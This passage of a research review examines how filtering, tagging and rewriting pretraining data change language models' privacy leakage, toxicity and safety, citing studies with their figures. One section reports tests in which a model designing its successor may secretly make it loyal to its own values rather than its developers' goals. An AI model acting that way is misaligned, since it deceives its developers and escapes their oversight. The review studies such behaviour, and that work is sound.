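Readers can only recognise a person from a trained model's output if the model repeats enough of the passage about them. If it does, masking names may not help much. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes a Llama 3 model trained further on patient records. In 200 passages the model had memorised, researchers found 128 pieces of potentially sensitive information beyond the standard identifiers, including diagnoses, family relationships and treatments. A pipeline would protect the dentist better by removing the sentence about her treatment, but it would need a classifier for sensitive facts to find that sentence.

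### Facts that nobody wrote down

A model can also reveal personal information that was never in its training data by inferring it from text in the prompt. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled attributes such as age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4 inferred 85.5% of these correctly. In one example, a commenter mentioned always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly concluded that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

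Staab and colleagues then used a Microsoft tool to mask every place, name, organisation, date, age and number it could find in the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the attributes that human labellers had found easiest to identify, but by only 8 points on the hardest. The evidence for the hardest attributes was in local expressions and other clues that the tool did not recognise as personal.

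Removing identifiers from the pretraining data would hardly affect a model's ability to infer a writer's location from a comment that mentions hook turns. The model only needs to know where people make hook turns, which it could learn from an encyclopedia, and the person trying to find the writer supplies the comment.

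## Does filtering change how a model behaves?

A model's behaviour doesn't always reflect what it has learned. It may have learned thousands of insults but hardly ever write one, or it may write an insult but fail to classify the same sentence as insulting. When developers filter out a kind of text, they remove examples the model might imitate, but also examples that would teach it to recognise that kind of text. Most experiments on this trade-off are about toxic text.

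### Less toxic output, weaker detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some versions, they removed every document that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. To measure toxic output, they gave each model the start of a text and scored its continuation with Perspective. To measure toxicity detection, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive text and tested it on new ones. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

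| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any with a word on C4's blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but made the models worse at detecting toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples. The loss was mostly on difficult cases. In the hardest round of examples written to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on another test it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

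The smaller changes in the last column may be noise, because the paper gives two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single detection test. The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, so some of the drop in performance may come from training on less text. But removing the least toxic documents improved detection slightly, which suggests the kind of text matters as well as the amount. The filtering and the scoring of the output both relied on Perspective, so any hateful text it fails to detect would count as harmless in both.

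Longpre and colleagues found that quality filters increased toxic output by 7% to 11%. They saw a similar increase when they removed the highest-quality text instead, and could not explain that increase from the quality scores.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text might make a model easier to correct after pretraining. Their argument depends on how a model represents concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as

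*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps with religion, for instance, suppressing toxicity will also affect what the model writes about religion. In a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the team added more examples of it.

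They then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4, adding between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. To test how easily toxic text could be distinguished inside each model, they trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head, one of several hundred small components that pass information between words. Adding 25% 4chan text raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point. But more of the classifiers became especially accurate, and the next step used only the 30 heads whose classifiers were most accurate.

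That step was steering, which shifts the activity of the chosen heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of two sets of prompts. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
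| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the same model was less toxic than the one trained only on C4, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the 4chan model was much less toxic on one set of prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other (14.3 against 13.3). Adding more than 10% 4chan text also reduced the benefit.

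Like steering, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers worked better on the 4chan model, which then scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7 for the C4 model. After ordinary training on example answers, the gap between the models was small (25.8 against 28.0). In a test of 200 attacks on the steered models, 38.5% succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model, a difference that could be due to chance.

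Both studies found that models learn to recognise toxicity partly from toxic text. Whether a developer should keep that text depends on who controls the finished model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can apply steering to every answer. If it releases the model for download, anyone can switch the steering off, leaving a more toxic model than filtering would have produced.

### Labelling text instead of deleting it

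A developer can also keep unwanted text but label it, so that the model learns the category along with the content. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using 124-million-parameter models trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored every sentence with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When the trained model generated text, they started it with the "good" marker. This method lowered the average toxicity probability of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, while scores on general tests stayed about the same.

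The team ran the same experiment with personal identifiers, using the number of names, places, organisations, email addresses and similar items per character as the score. Tagging and filtering both reduced it. Tagging worked better when used from the start of training, with a final score of 0.0013 compared with 0.0018 when the team introduced it halfway through. Filtering moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method they tried, and the team used closeness to GPT-3 as a rough measure of general ability. *KLUE* (2021), which describes Korean language tests and models, also reports a trade-off between removing identifiers and performance.

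This score is a poor measure of privacy, because it counts "Paris" as well as a home phone number. A model could get a better score by mentioning fewer people and places of any kind. Tagging also leaves private text in the corpus, so a model could still learn that Tom Reyes has hepatitis. A user who can enter the "bad" marker might then get the model to reveal it.

Later results for tagging are mixed. Li and colleagues tested two other tagging methods, which lowered toxicity from 41.4 to about 20 on the ToxiGen prompts but only from 31.2 to between 28 and 30 on RealToxicityPrompts.

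### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined tagging with rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 to explain the harm. One page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. They turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons in the style of web articles.

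The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on increasingly rich mixtures of this text. After the usual safety training, all the models they compared refused almost every harmful request. Differences appeared when they trained the models a little further on school maths problems, a step that can weaken earlier safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
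| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning markers added | 8.4% |

For the last row, the team scattered a warning marker through harmful pages. As the model wrote, their software repeatedly discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When they introduced the marker only after pretraining, the model still answered about 30% of harmful requests.

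The second row is the evidence that filtering alone can make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest this happens because a model trained only on safe pages has never learned how to respond to harmful ones. But the difference is only five points between two models, and keeping only the safest pages also changes which subjects the model learns about. Most of the later improvement came from refusals, lessons and markers, so that improvement does not show that a model needs the original harmful pages. Deletion can even help with refusals when a subject has its own vocabulary, as Rathi and Radford found after removing medical tokens.

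Nobody seems to have published a failed replication of these results, but the main follow-up is by an overlapping team. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, compared starting these measures at the beginning, after 20% of training and after 60%. With ordinary text generation, models were often most robust if they had first trained for a while on safe text alone. When the software also steered the model away from harmful continuations, starting at the beginning worked better.

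Rewriting could protect privacy by keeping the argument about parking and leaving out the remark about Tom Reyes's illness. The model doing the rewriting would have to recognise the remark and omit it. The summaries that Pham and colleagues tested sometimes included names they were supposed to leave out, which suggests that such a model would make mistakes.

### Text about how AI systems behave

A model might also imitate descriptions of AI systems, because developers tell it that it is one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one corpus, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, including science fiction about evil machines, which cut the main training text by 9.3%. For two others, they kept that text and added invented documents, about 1% of each corpus, in which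 AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems behaved badly in one corpus and well in the other.

In each test question, the model had to choose between two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For the last column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

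| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After | After, with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Much of the effect of filtering disappeared in post-training. Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training but only 4 points after it. Adding good examples lowered it by 36 points before and about 22 after. The invented documents covered the same scenarios as the questions in the table, but their effect was nearly as large on 1,503 other questions with no matching documents.

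After post-training, the model with added bad examples chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model did. As in Li and colleagues' work on toxic text, exposure seems to have made the behaviour easier to correct. But when Tice and colleagues added bad examples only during the last 9% of training, the model chose the bad action 67% of the time before post-training and still 45% of the time after it. The timing therefore matters, but they have no clear explanation for the pattern.

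The unfiltered model's 44.7% is weaker evidence of bad behaviour than it seems, because choosing at random would give 50%. That model also had the strongest bias towards one answer position. The team averaged over both orders of the answers, so this bias pulls the score towards 50% whatever the model would otherwise choose. It may account for part of the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models, but it can't explain the 9.2%, or the 67% for the model given bad examples late.

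The models answered only short multiple-choice questions, and the team trained each version once. Adding good examples also lowered the average score on general tests by 2 to 4 points. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study of attempts to teach models compassion, likewise reports that training on documents was more effective than training on examples of instructions and answers.

### Has anyone tested this with private text?

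No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical chat models with and without private disclosures and compared how well they recognised or protected such disclosures. Korbak and colleagues measured only how often a model wrote identifiers. Some of the refusals that Maini and colleagues added were about privacy violations, but their main results combine all kinds of harmful requests.

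In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) further trained small models that label text, rather than write it, on about two million hospital notes. One version of the notes had markers in place of names and dates, and the other had realistic substitutes. When asked to fill in a missing doctor's name, a model trained on markers wrote an asterisk, while its counterpart trained on substitutes wrote "Jones". The team then trained the models to find identifiers in other medical records and was surprised that the best model trained on markers beat its counterpart. Neither version of the notes kept the patients' real details, so the experiment does not show what a model loses when it never sees them.

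A study of later training suggests a different conclusion from the work on toxicity. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained six existing models further on harmless-looking data, including user information and emotional conversations. The models became more likely to share information inappropriately, although their scores on standard safety tests stayed high. Exposure to personal text might therefore teach a model to treat sharing it as normal. But training on code that prints internal variables had a similar effect, so private disclosures can't be the only cause. Pretraining may also work differently because it uses far more varied text.

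The toxicity results suggest that a model trained without private disclosures would be worse at recognising them. However, a model can also learn privacy norms from laws, professional codes and advice columns, which a good filter would leave in. To find out, a team could train models on five versions of one corpus, all with the same number of tokens:

- the full corpus
- the corpus without pages that disclose a private fact
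- the corpus without an equal amount of text on the same subjects that discloses nothing
- the corpus with every disclosure rewritten to be about an invented person
- the full corpus with a marker in front of every disclosure

The third version is necessary because a filter that removes disclosures also removes text about illness and crime. If the second model did worse than the third, the disclosures themselves must teach a model something. If the fourth did as well as the first, developers could remove real people's secrets without making the model worse at recognising secrets.

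The team could test recognition with cases in which the words stay the same but the recipient changes, like the question about Jordan's health condition. They could test protection by putting a private fact about someone in the prompt and asking the model to write an email to that person's employer. They would also need questions about public figures, since a model that refuses to discuss anyone would otherwise get a perfect score. They should run every test before and after post-training, and again after harmless further training like that of Goel and colleagues.

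The main difficulty is that the disclosures a filter misses could be enough to teach the second model what disclosures look like. The team could first run a smaller experiment on an artificial corpus, writing every disclosure itself. The full experiment would need about 1,100 test cases to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. Training each version of the model twice would cost about $350,000, based on the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues estimate for their own training runs.
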